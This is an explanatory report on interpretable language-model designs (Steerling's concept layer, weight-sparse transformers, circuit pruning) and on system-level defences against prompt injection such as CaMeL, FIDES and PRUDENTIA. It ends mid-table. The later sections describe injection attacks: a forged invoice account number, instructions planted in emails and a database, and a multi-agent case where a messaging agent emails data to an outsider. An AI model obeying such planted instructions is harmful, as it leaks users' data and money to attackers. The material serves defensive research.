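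Two further measures push the model to rely on its concepts properly. First, the training program randomly drops the residual, in 10% of cases at first and 30% later. Second, it replaces the model's predictions of known concepts with the true labels, always at the start, then half the time, and never by the end. This limits leakage in the same way as independent training. Madsen and colleagues warn that the language error can push extra information into predicted concepts, so some leakage may return as the program stops using the true labels.

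The training text, at 1.35 trillion tokens, was too long for people to label, so Guide Labs had a language model describe 44 million short passages with free-form tags. It grouped the 14 million different tags into clusters and had the language model name each cluster. Guide Labs then removed incoherent clusters, merged duplicates, and trained a smaller model to apply the resulting concepts to the rest of the text.

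### Tracing and steering an output

Guide Labs says that over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concepts, and the technical paper gives 87.6% for a later version. Both figures combine known and discovered concepts, so they don't show how much of an output a reader could explain through named concepts. In the "serve" example, the concepts contribute 3.9 of 4.5, or 87%, but the named ones contribute only 1.8, or 40%.

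The residual's importance is also hard to judge. Guide Labs reports that removing it from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But Madsen and colleagues kept it because leaving it out reduced performance too much in trials with models of about 1 billion parameters.

Steerling can also trace an output to words in the prompt. It uses integrated gradients, a method that gradually changes the numbers representing a word from those of a mask to those of the word itself, and adds up the effect on the output along the way. Steerling's training included many masks, so the method starts from a kind of input the model was trained on, whereas a standard model is not trained on blanks. But each word in training was either masked or present, so the model was not trained on the points in between.

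Steerling searches about 11 billion stored passages of training data for ones similar to its output. In the announcement, Guide Labs says this traces an output to the training data that "drove" it, but Madsen and colleagues claim only similarity. They don't estimate how the output would change if a passage had been missing from training, which would take far too much computing. They also mention PRISM, a model that looks up training data through a layer of learned prototypes, so the lookup is part of the model's structure.

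An engineer steers the model by adding a concept's numbers to *h* and to the earlier layers that produce it, or by subtracting them. Simple subtraction can make unrelated words more likely, as happened with "problem" and "breakpoints" when Madsen and colleagues subtracted a concept for academic publishing. They now reduce the probability of only the words that the concept makes more likely.

Steering did not work well at first. After the main training run, about a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly Madsen and colleagues added them. They then trained the model to respond to added concepts, using text with labels for individual tokens. For 72 concepts, a language model scored from 0 to 2 both how clearly the concept appeared and how well the text read.

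| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the concept in the prompt, before steering training | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, before steering training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after it | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering makes the concept appear more clearly than asking the model for it does, but the text reads worse, so the two methods score about the same overall. Guide Labs also says steering can replace thousands of safety training examples. This benchmark doesn't test that claim, since it uses random concepts and doesn't measure whether the model becomes safer.

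### Performance and scale

The base model averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks. The comparison models are older open models of similar size, and their scores come from their developers' reports, so test conditions may differ.

| Model | Average on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% |
| **Steerling-8B** | **51.6%** |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% |
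| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% |

Madsen and colleagues say Steerling scores within about 10% of its rivals on average, although the rivals used two to sixteen times as much computing. That average is roughly right, but Steerling scores 23% lower than OLMo 2. The version trained to follow instructions falls further behind, scoring 33.6% on six benchmarks against 54.7% for LLaDA, another diffusion model.

These comparisons cannot separate the effect of readability from the effect of less training. A better test is to train models that differ only in whether they have concepts. Madsen and colleagues did this for diffusion models and standard left-to-right models, at four levels of computing spanning a factor of about a thousand. They conclude that concepts reduce performance by a small amount that does not grow with scale. One reason is that the list of concepts stays the same length while the rest of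 the model grows. The concept layer makes up 89% of a model with 10 million parameters, but about 4% of Steerling.

They also claim that larger training runs make models more readable. Among these smaller models, those trained with more computing recognized concepts better, had less overlap between known and discovered concepts, had a smaller residual, and showed a closer match between each concept's name and the words it makes more likely.

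Steerling's own results give this claim mixed support. Madsen and colleagues used the small models to predict Steerling's measurements. A formula based only on total computing predicted an overlap of 2.16, where lower is better. The actual value was 1.55, which they present as better than expected. But it was worse than the 0.62 predicted by a second formula, which treated model size and training text separately and fitted the small diffusion models more closely. Overlap also rose sharply in the last third of Steerling's main training run, which the small trials had not predicted, and further training only partly reversed the rise. The trend is encouraging, but a single large model cannot show that it will continue.

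### When a concept's name misleads

A model trained to match concept labels may seem readable even though its labels are misleading. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. The concept's contribution to each word would still be exact, and turning it down would change the final score exactly as predicted. But a reader who saw "sports" beside a sentence would not know that part of the contribution came from gender.

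Their main evidence on names comes from a study with human annotators. For each of 100 concepts, annotators saw only the words that were unusually common in passages labeled with that concept. In 55% of responses they found a recognizable idea, and in 17% they called the words incoherent. For 34 of the concepts, annotators then rated several names from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. The language model's names averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 or less for names taken from similar but different concepts.

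This is good evidence that most of the names suit the labelled passages. But the names were created before Steerling, so the study cannot show what Steerling's concepts respond to. In the closest test of the trained model, a language model rated how well the words that each concept makes more likely fit its name, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. The "sports" concept could also score well on this test by favouring words like "match" and "goal", even if it responded partly to gender.

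Guide Labs also reports that, given one passage that contains a known concept and one that doesn't, Steerling ranks the first higher 96.2% of the time. In the technical paper, the labels used to test concept recognition come from the same automatic labeller that supplied the training labels, so Steerling would get credit for copying the labeller's mistakes. A language model rated the relevance of that labeller's labels on new passages at 2.94 out of 5 on average.

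Outsiders could test the released model more directly by changing the object, as Barbiero and colleagues suggest. They could take reports of women's football matches, change only the names and pronouns to men's, and see whether "sports" becomes more or less active. If it does, the label "sports" leaves out something the concept responds to. Testers would have to repeat this for many concepts and many possible hidden meanings, and finding no change would rule out only the meanings they tested.

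Even a perfect name would leave most of the computation unexplained. "Tennis" added 1.2 to the score for "serve", but that doesn't show how the transformer identified tennis as the topic of the passage. Madsen and colleagues say that their guarantee does not cover every neuron. Likewise, the hospital's model shows a bone-spur value of 0.2 but not why the network missed the spur. To make the layers before the named concepts readable, developers would have to change how they train the whole network, for example by allowing far fewer connections inside it.

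## Training language models so that their parts can be read

Several research groups are trying to make the transformer itself readable, not just a layer of named concepts placed after it. They limit how many connections it has, how many of its parts can be active at once, or which parts can exchange information.

### Why an ordinary transformer is hard to read

For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each position in the list is a channel. Every layer reads these lists and adds the result of its calculation back to them. An attention layer copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. A feed-forward layer processes each token separately, using units called neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the channels, and the result (its activation) determines how much it adds to each channel.

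In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost no weight is exactly zero. If the residual stream has 2,048 channels, each neuron reads from and writes to all of them, so an engineer studying one neuron has 4,096 weights to consider.

A single neuron also tends to respond to many unrelated things. A common hypothesis, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron has to represent several. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, produced this effect deliberately. They built a small model whose neurons mostly have one recognizable role each, then trained a dense feed-forward layer to imitate the original. Each neuron in the dense layer mixed the roles of about 150 original neurons.

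### Holding most weights at zero

At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. Each training step works like this:

1. The program updates all the weights, as in ordinary training.
2. In each table of weights, it keeps the ones furthest from zero and sets the rest to 0. If the weights are 0.8, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.6 and it may keep two, they become 0.8, 0, 0 and −0.6.
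3. The next update can change a zeroed weight again. If that weight is now among the largest, the program keeps it and drops another.

The program starts with a dense model and, over the first half of training, lowers the number of weights that can be nonzero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. The researchers also allow only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero. They train the models on Python code written by other OpenAI models, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive.

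In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes its predictions worse but its workings simpler. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights made better predictions and had simpler workings, because training could choose from more places to put them.

### Isolating the circuit for one task

A circuit is a set of parts and connections that together perform one task. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. To find a task's circuit, they prune the model. They give each part (a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream) an on/off switch. A program then learns which switches to leave on by minimizing

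(error on the task) + *k* × (number of parts left on).

A part that is turned off is fixed at its average activation over the training text, so it can no longer respond to the input. The researchers look for the smallest circuit with an error of 0.15, which means giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%.

They then test whether the circuit is sufficient by switching off everything else and seeing whether it still performs the task. To test whether it is necessary, they switch off only the circuit. The circuits still performed the tasks on their own, and the model's performance on those tasks collapsed without them.

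For the same accuracy on a task, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well overall.

### How a model closes a quotation mark

Python programmers can put text between single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. Suppose the code so far is `print("hello`. The sparse model chooses the closing mark in three steps:

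1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron has a positive activation at any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. A later attention layer compares a number at the last token, called the query, with a number at each earlier token, called the key. It copies most from the tokens where the two match best. The key here comes from the first neuron, so the layer copies from the opening mark and ignores "hello".
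3. What it copies, called the value, comes from the second neuron. A positive value makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections, few enough to draw on a whiteboard. Its two neurons and its attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 32 of which play no role in this task. Only some of the circuit's parts keep a single meaning across all the training text.

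### Predicting a mistake from a circuit

Another task is to close a Python list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found that the model detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and compares the average with a threshold. This method should fail on long lists. Suppose the threshold is 0.07. Two opening brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, so the model correctly closes both. In 200 tokens the average is 0.01, so the model would close only one of them.

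The full model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers could also fool the sparse model by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. The circuit led to correct predictions about the full model on new kinds of input, which is better evidence than the diagram of the quotation circuit.

The researchers still spent about a day understanding each of the three circuits they studied closely, and they removed leftover parts by hand. The main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace it without already knowing the task.

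### Does pruning find the real circuit?

Pruning can produce a small, readable circuit that the full model doesn't use. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller. Drori also invented a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. A sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she" as the right words, needed about 10 parts.

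Another of Drori's tasks uses sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which the model should complete with "him". The two people in the pruning examples always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by using either Leo's gender or the opposite of Mia's. The full model was not using the opposite of the second person's gender, because it gave the right answer a probability of 81% on average even when both people had the same gender. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs found a circuit that failed on these same-gender sentences.

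The necessity test may not catch this problem. It shows that the full model depends on a part, but that part may do something different once pruning has switched off its neighbours. In one of Drori's circuits, a part detected questions after pruning but not in the original model.

Drori set unused parts to zero instead of to their averages. This usually gave smaller circuits, but Drori acknowledges that they may be less faithful. Drori also says the results count against the pruning method and not against sparse training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues accept that their circuits are not fully faithful. They describe a stricter test that would replace each unused part's activation with values it takes on other text, and early trials suggested that this test is much harder to pass. The bracket circuit has extra support from its correct predictions, but a circuit that has passed only the two pruning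 tests needs further checks.

### Reading one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without choosing tasks in advance. They set one weight to zero, ran the model on a large sample of text, and recorded where its predictions changed most. A language model then read the text at those places and wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions of when the weight matters, each as a short program that can check whether any given token fits the description.

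Suppose the model's average error is 2.0000 with a certain weight and 2.0010 without it. According to one candidate description, the weight matters near words about speaking, such as "shouted". If the researchers restore the weight only there, the error falls to 2.0002, which recovers 80% of the lost performance. If they restore it everywhere else instead, the error is 2.0009, which recovers only 10%. The description passes because they require at least 75% in the first case and at most 25% in the second. They also reject descriptions that apply to more than half of the text, since a description that applied to all of it would otherwise pass.

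They then tested each weight's best description on fresh text. The last column counts only the weights whose descriptions reliably passed on average across ten fresh samples.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on fresh text | Passed reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (Python) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (stories) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
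| Pythia-70m, dense (general text) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training text. Sparse training raised the share of weights with a reliable description about sixfold. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights that affect predictions most had a reliable description.

But even in OpenAI's model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable short description. Where a description exists, it identifies when the weight matters, but a reader would still have to work out what the weight does in those cases.

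### The cost of sparse training

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues report that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up those blocks. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks, but only about 60 trillion with the more flexible circuits that could skip the zeros. The researchers think sparse models can be made more efficient, but not as efficient as dense ones, even with specialized hardware.

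They also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Steerling, which is small by current standards, has 8 billion parameters. A year after the OpenAI paper, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes both the size limit and the extra computing as unsolved problems.

The loss in performance depends on how much of the model has to be readable. Madsen and colleagues lost little performance by adding named concepts, but this left the transformer below the concept layer mostly unchanged.

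### Five ways to design for readability

The survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues sorts readable designs into five groups by what makes them readable. The groups can overlap.

| Principle | How it makes a model readable | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency | Each step is a calculation with a clear meaning | Additive models | Less expressive power, less efficient training |
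| Concept alignment | Internal values match human concepts | Concept bottlenecks | Concepts may need labels and can limit what the model expresses |
| Representational decomposability | Different kinds of information stay apart | Backpack models, which keep separate vectors for a word's different senses | Separation is hard to enforce without labels or a loss of flexibility |
| Explicit modularization | A router sends each input to a few specialized modules | Mixture-of-experts models | Routing complicates training |
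| Latent sparsity | Training leaves few connections or parts in use | Weight-sparse transformers | Training is harder, and the model may be less robust |

A model can meet one of these principles and still be unreadable to people. A mixture-of-experts model shows which modules processed a word, but Korznikov and colleagues point out that the units inside those modules can still respond to many unrelated things.

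Their Sparse Transformer belongs to the last group, but it limits the number of active neurons instead of connections. Each feed-forward layer has 8,192 neurons, and for each token the model keeps the 8 with the highest activations and sets the rest to zero. The model has five layers and was trained on short children's stories.

A language model tested readability by describing a neuron from the passages that activated it most, then using only that description to judge which of 20 other passages would activate it. It was right 86.6% of the time for neurons in the Sparse Transformer and 60.5% for those in a dense model with the same prediction error. Guessing would give 50%. The Sparse Transformer's circuits were also small. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", it predicts "eat", and 11 neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of the probability it gives that word.

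Korznikov and colleagues also trained 35 models with different widths and numbers of active neurons. They fitted the formula

error = 1.696 × *M*^−0.038 × *K*^−0.015,

where *M* is the width of the feed-forward layers relative to the residual stream and *K* is the number of active neurons. According to the formula, reducing *K* from 64 to 8 requires layers only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the error the same. They conclude that large readable models may not have to perform worse.

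That estimate compares one sparse model with another. The dense model that matched the Sparse Transformer's error had only an eighth as many neurons, so the 2.3 understates the full penalty for readability. All 35 models were tiny and were trained on the same stories, so the formula is weak evidence about a model thousands of times larger.

### Separating the flow of information

In an ordinary transformer, attention and feed-forward layers add to the same residual stream, which makes it hard to tell which layer contributed what. In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) split this stream into a token stream, which only attention layers write to, and a context stream, which only feed-forward layers write to. Both kinds of layer can read the sum of the two streams.

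Kerce and Fox also restrict the attention heads, which are units within an attention layer that copy different information in parallel. An ordinary layer mixes the heads' results freely. In the version they recommend, a single number controls how much one head passes to another, so with six heads a reader has a table of 36 numbers to check at each mixing step. In the strictest version, neither the attention heads nor the matching sections of the feed-forward layers exchange information when they write to the streams.

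The models had about 29 million parameters and were trained on grade-school teaching materials. Prediction error was 2.5% higher in the recommended version and 8% higher in the strictest one than in a baseline with free mixing. That baseline also had two streams, so these percentages don't include the increase from splitting the stream, which was about 3% in a separate comparison.

When Kerce and Fox removed the token stream from a trained model, the error rose by 36%, while removing the context stream raised it by 9.5%. The two streams therefore carry different information, but a reader can't learn from this result what any particular head does. The recommended version also leaves the feed-forward layers dense.

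*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) replaces attention entirely with 32 channels in each layer (separate from those of the residual stream). Each channel has a learned list of numbers called a prototype. A token writes mostly to the channels whose prototypes it resembles, and each channel keeps a running average in which older tokens can fade. Later tokens read from the channels in a similar way. Because a channel averages everything it receives, unrelated meanings would blur together, which encourages each channel to specialize. Some prototypes came to represent concepts that people can name, such as "woman", and the researchers could change the model's behaviour by editing the prototypes.

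In the largest test, the Prototype Transformer had a perplexity of 29.5, 14% higher than the 25.8 of a standard transformer of similar design. A smaller version also made poor use of longer texts. When the researchers doubled the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, its perplexity rose from 80.7 to 83.0, while the standard model's fell from 62.7 to 61.9. However, a language model that judged pairs of generated texts rated the Prototype Transformer's writing slightly higher. The Prototype Transformer has the same feed-forward layers as a standard transformer, so those layers remain hard to read.

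Kerce and Fox's percentages are increases in prediction error, while the Prototype Transformer's is an increase in perplexity, which is *e* raised to the prediction error. Kerce and Fox's 8% increase in error, from 2.42 to 2.62, would be a 22% increase in perplexity, and their 2.5% increase would be about 6%. The Prototype Transformer's 14% lies between these two figures, although the training texts differ too much for a precise comparison.

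### Connecting sparse models to existing ones

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes getting around the inefficiency of sparse training either by finding more efficient ways to train readable models or by extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried the second approach by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a bridge between them before each layer. Each bridge is a pair of translators. One converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other converts them back. The training aims to let a calculation start in one model and finish in the other.

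They gave both models code with a double opening quotation mark, then changed the sparse model's quotation channel to the value it would have for a single mark. When they translated this change into the dense model, its probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit had a weaker effect on another task, deciding whether a line of code should end in a colon. Both experiments used four-layer models, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

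Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, skip sparse training. They approximate a dense table of weights *W* by multiplying two tables that consist mostly of zeros:

*W* ≈ *AB*

Each column of *A*, with the matching row of *B*, forms a unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. Researchers can search these units for circuits. These circuits usually had fewer connections than circuits from other methods that approximated the original model equally closely. The other methods also used over 100 times as much data.

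Yan and colleagues applied this to Qwen3.5-27B, but replaced only one of its many tables. In the much smaller GPT-2 Small, they replaced all 48 tables in the attention and feed-forward layers. They then retrained the remaining nonzero values, because small errors could add up across so many tables. The result is still an approximation, so an explanation of it may not be true of the original model. A developer could avoid this problem by deploying the approximation and accepting any loss of performance.

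### What a small circuit says about a frontier model

When Leo Gao (2025) announced the OpenAI work on the AI Alignment Forum, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how it could scale to larger circuits, such as those for the goals and principles a model uses to make important decisions. Such circuits would presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

They would also be harder to test. Closing a quotation mark has one right answer, and a programmer can describe a good method in advance, but nobody can do the same for how a model should weigh a user's request against a safety rule. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues accept that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Even in their small models, most of the computation remains unexplained.

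The circuits do give some evidence about dense models, since sparse and dense models both failed on long nested lists. The same tokens also tend to be hard for both kinds to predict. Some simple methods therefore plausibly recur in much larger models. The OpenAI researchers want to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020, and use their circuits as a guide to what to look for in frontier models. But even if a frontier model handles brackets the way a sparse model does, it could use a completely different method to decide whether to deceive someone.

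The researchers also suggest training a sparse model, with bridges to a frontier model, on a narrow but important kind of behaviour such as deception or refusal. This would take far fewer resources than explaining everything the frontier model does. To show that the resulting circuit explains the behaviour, they could repeat the test they used for brackets by using the circuit to predict new situations in which the frontier model would deceive someone, then checking whether it does.

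## Keeping untrusted input from giving a deployed system orders

A deployed language model reads text from strangers, however carefully its developers protected the training data. Assistants built on these models read emails, web pages and invoices, and use tools to send messages or pay bills. In a prompt injection, someone puts an instruction in such a text, for example to forward the user's private mail, and the model wrongly treats it as an order.

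### Orders and data in one stream

Ordinary software can keep orders and data apart. A payment program receives the command to pay through one route and the payee's name through another, so entering "Delete All Files" as the name doesn't delete anything. A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of an email as one sequence of tokens, and it has to infer from wording and position which parts to obey.

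In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) calls this mixing the "original sin" of language models. He named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which a program runs text typed into a form as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed text separately, but nobody knows a reliable way to do the same inside a language model. As Schneier and Raghavan point out, no mechanism marks which tokens have authority. If a developer puts special markers around untrusted text, an attacker can include the same markers in that text.

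Schneier and Ottenheimer classify prompt injection as a failure of input integrity. It is also a failure of processing integrity, because someone without authorization has changed what the system does.

### Biba's rule and its modern form

In the 1970s, Kenneth Biba proposed a way to stop unreliable material from corrupting reliable material. His model ranks programs and data by integrity. A program may not read data ranked below it or write to data ranked above it. This reverses the military rules for secrecy, which stop secret information from flowing down to people without clearance.

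Under Biba's rule, an assistant with the power to make payments could never open an email from a stranger. Newer designs let it read the email but restrict what it can do as a result. They label each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and label anything derived from both kinds as untrusted. Before the assistant takes an action with real consequences, ordinary software checks the labels. The software blocks any untrusted influence on the action, so it doesn't have to recognize an attack. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) likewise concludes that unsafe behaviour can come from influence and not only from content.

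Labels can also protect secrets. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) attach a list of permitted readers to each piece of data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Labeling data as untrusted is difficult because the labels spread. After a model reads one web page, software has to treat everything the model writes as untrusted, because it cannot determine which input words shaped the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the result label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels become useless. A practical design therefore has to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

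### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), uses two models. Suppose a user writes, "Find Bob's email address in my last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting." In Willison's account, CaMeL works like this:

1. A privileged model reads the request, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
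2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. The privileged model never sees the email.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter passes the email to a quarantined model. This model has no tools, and its answer must have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter tags the answer with its source and with who may read it. The address came from the email, so it is untrusted.
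5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy. If the address is one the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

An instruction in the email cannot add an action, because the program was complete before either model processed the email. It could still cause the quarantined model to return an attacker's address. Willison's 2023 proposal for the two-model arrangement had no defence against this, and CaMeL's tags and policies add one. *CaMeLoT* (2026) criticizes these policies as "temporally local". A policy that checks one action at a time is poorly suited to enforcing a rule about a sequence of actions, such as never paying the same bill twice.

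The program also makes the assistant easier to understand. A user can read the program before it runs, and changing a line changes what the assistant does. The program is therefore a faithful account of the assistant's actions, although it doesn't show why the privileged model chose them.

### An invoice with a changed bank account

Suppose Ana runs a bakery and tells her assistant, "Pay Miller's March invoice." An attacker has broken into Miller's mailbox and replaced the account number on the invoice. The assistant's program finds the invoice, extracts the amount and the account number, and requests a payment. The bakery's policy sets a separate condition for each part of that request.

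| Part of the payment | Source | Label | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to pay | Ana's request | Trusted | Must be trusted | Pass |
| Amount, €2,400 | Invoice | Untrusted | May be untrusted, up to the total of Ana's order | Pass |
| Account number | Invoice | Untrusted | Must be trusted | **Blocked** |

The untrusted label on the account number stops the payment, even though nothing in the system detected that the number had changed. If the program had taken the number from a supplier list that only Ana can edit, the number would have been labeled trusted and the money would have gone to Miller's real account.

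Suppose that Miller really has changed banks. The label still blocks the payment, because it records where the account number came from, not whether it is right. The assistant shows Ana the account number and its source, and asks what to do. She should call Miller on a phone number she already has, since an attacker could have changed the one on the invoice too. She can then approve this payment, or add the new account to her supplier list so that next month's payment goes through without the assistant asking her. If she clicks "approve" without checking, a forged invoice will be paid despite the policy.

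Ana could also declare the data itself trustworthy. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) call this endorsement in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, and they built an agent called PRUDENTIA that lets users do it. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. For Miller's invoice, Ana needs to endorse only the account number. Endorsing the whole invoice would be riskier, because any instruction hidden in it would also become trusted.

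### FIDES and planning one step at a time

CaMeL's program can include branches for situations that the privileged model predicts. But it cannot carry out a request like "Do the tasks on my list", because the actions depend on the list, which the privileged model never receives.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, chooses one action at a time. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, or have a quarantined model answer a question about the text in a fixed format. For example, it could ask whether an email contains a meeting request and accept only "yes" or "no". The email can still cause a wrong answer, but a yes or no is too short to convey a new instruction, so a policy may let the planner act on the answer.

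The planner can also open the variable and read the full text. From then on, its context is untrusted, so the policy blocks actions such as payments unless a person approves them. FIDES can therefore handle more kinds of request than CaMeL, but it may have to stop partway through to ask for approval.

It does not fully protect secrets. Suppose an assistant sends an outsider a meeting invitation only if a confidential file mentions a merger. The outsider learns about the merger from the invitation, although no text from the file has left the company. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks because preventing them would block too many useful actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) warns that attackers can make leaks of this kind efficient.

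### What protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and attacks hidden in the data. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. With FIDES, 21 succeeded when it hid untrusted text but checked no policies, and none succeeded when it also checked policies. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

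| Agent | Workplace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Policy checks only | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Task completion fell sharply in banking because many of the tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. A better model made some of the drops smaller. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

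Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels were certain to cover every attack. Their result of zero successful attacks therefore shows only that the checks work when the labels are right. A company would have to choose its labels without knowing where the next attack will come from.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an AgentDojo task in which the agent has to pay a bill whose contents the attack overwrites. No agent could complete that task, whatever its defence, so AgentDojo's measure of performance under attack can overstate how much a defence reduces performance.

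CaMeL reduces task completion less in newer models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 112 professional tasks in which several agents work together. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They tested CaMeL without its data policies, which might block more legitimate work. Without those policies, CaMeL would also have paid the false account on Ana's invoice.

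Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to the protected agents. Unprotected agents are scored as if they could act freely, but companies usually make a person approve each consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted only the AgentDojo tasks that agents completed without needing approval. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent completed 24.3%, FIDES 50.1% and PRUDENTIA 59.1%. PRUDENTIA did better because its planner knows the labels and policies and can avoid opening untrusted text until it has to.

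Fewer requests for approval may also improve security, since people who see too many start clicking "yes" automatically. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would always reject a malicious action, so their experiments don't measure how often a tired person would approve one.

### Building narrower agents

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that a general-purpose agent built on today's models can offer reliable guarantees, and they recommend building agents for limited jobs. Their guiding principle, which is close to Biba's, is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six patterns that developers can combine.

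| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Influence the choice by tampering with the request itself |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading any outside data | Change the text of an email that the plan sends |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Make a file count as an invoice when it isn't one |
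| Dual LLM | A planner directs a quarantined model and handles its answers only as named variables | Corrupt a value, such as an address |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a full program, as in CaMeL | Corrupt the data that the program uses |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps taken before the deletion |

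The last pattern deals with malicious users. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to make it offer a huge discount. The system turns the request into a database search, deletes the customer's words, and has the model write the quote from the search results alone.

A customer-service chatbot with ten possible actions can use the strictest pattern and lose little. An assistant that has to fix software or manage someone's inbox needs more freedom, so its developers have to accept more of the risks in the right-hand column.

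### Agents that work together or use a screen

The protection can fail when one protected agent gives work to another. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants. The coordinator got the records from a database agent and delegated the sending to a messaging agent. All three ran CaMeL without data policies. Someone had planted an instruction in the database, and the database agent and the coordinator correctly treated it as data. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, whose planner trusted the whole request. The messaging agent sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to an outsider.

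Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Their extension of CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. They tested it on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks per model.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Extended CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
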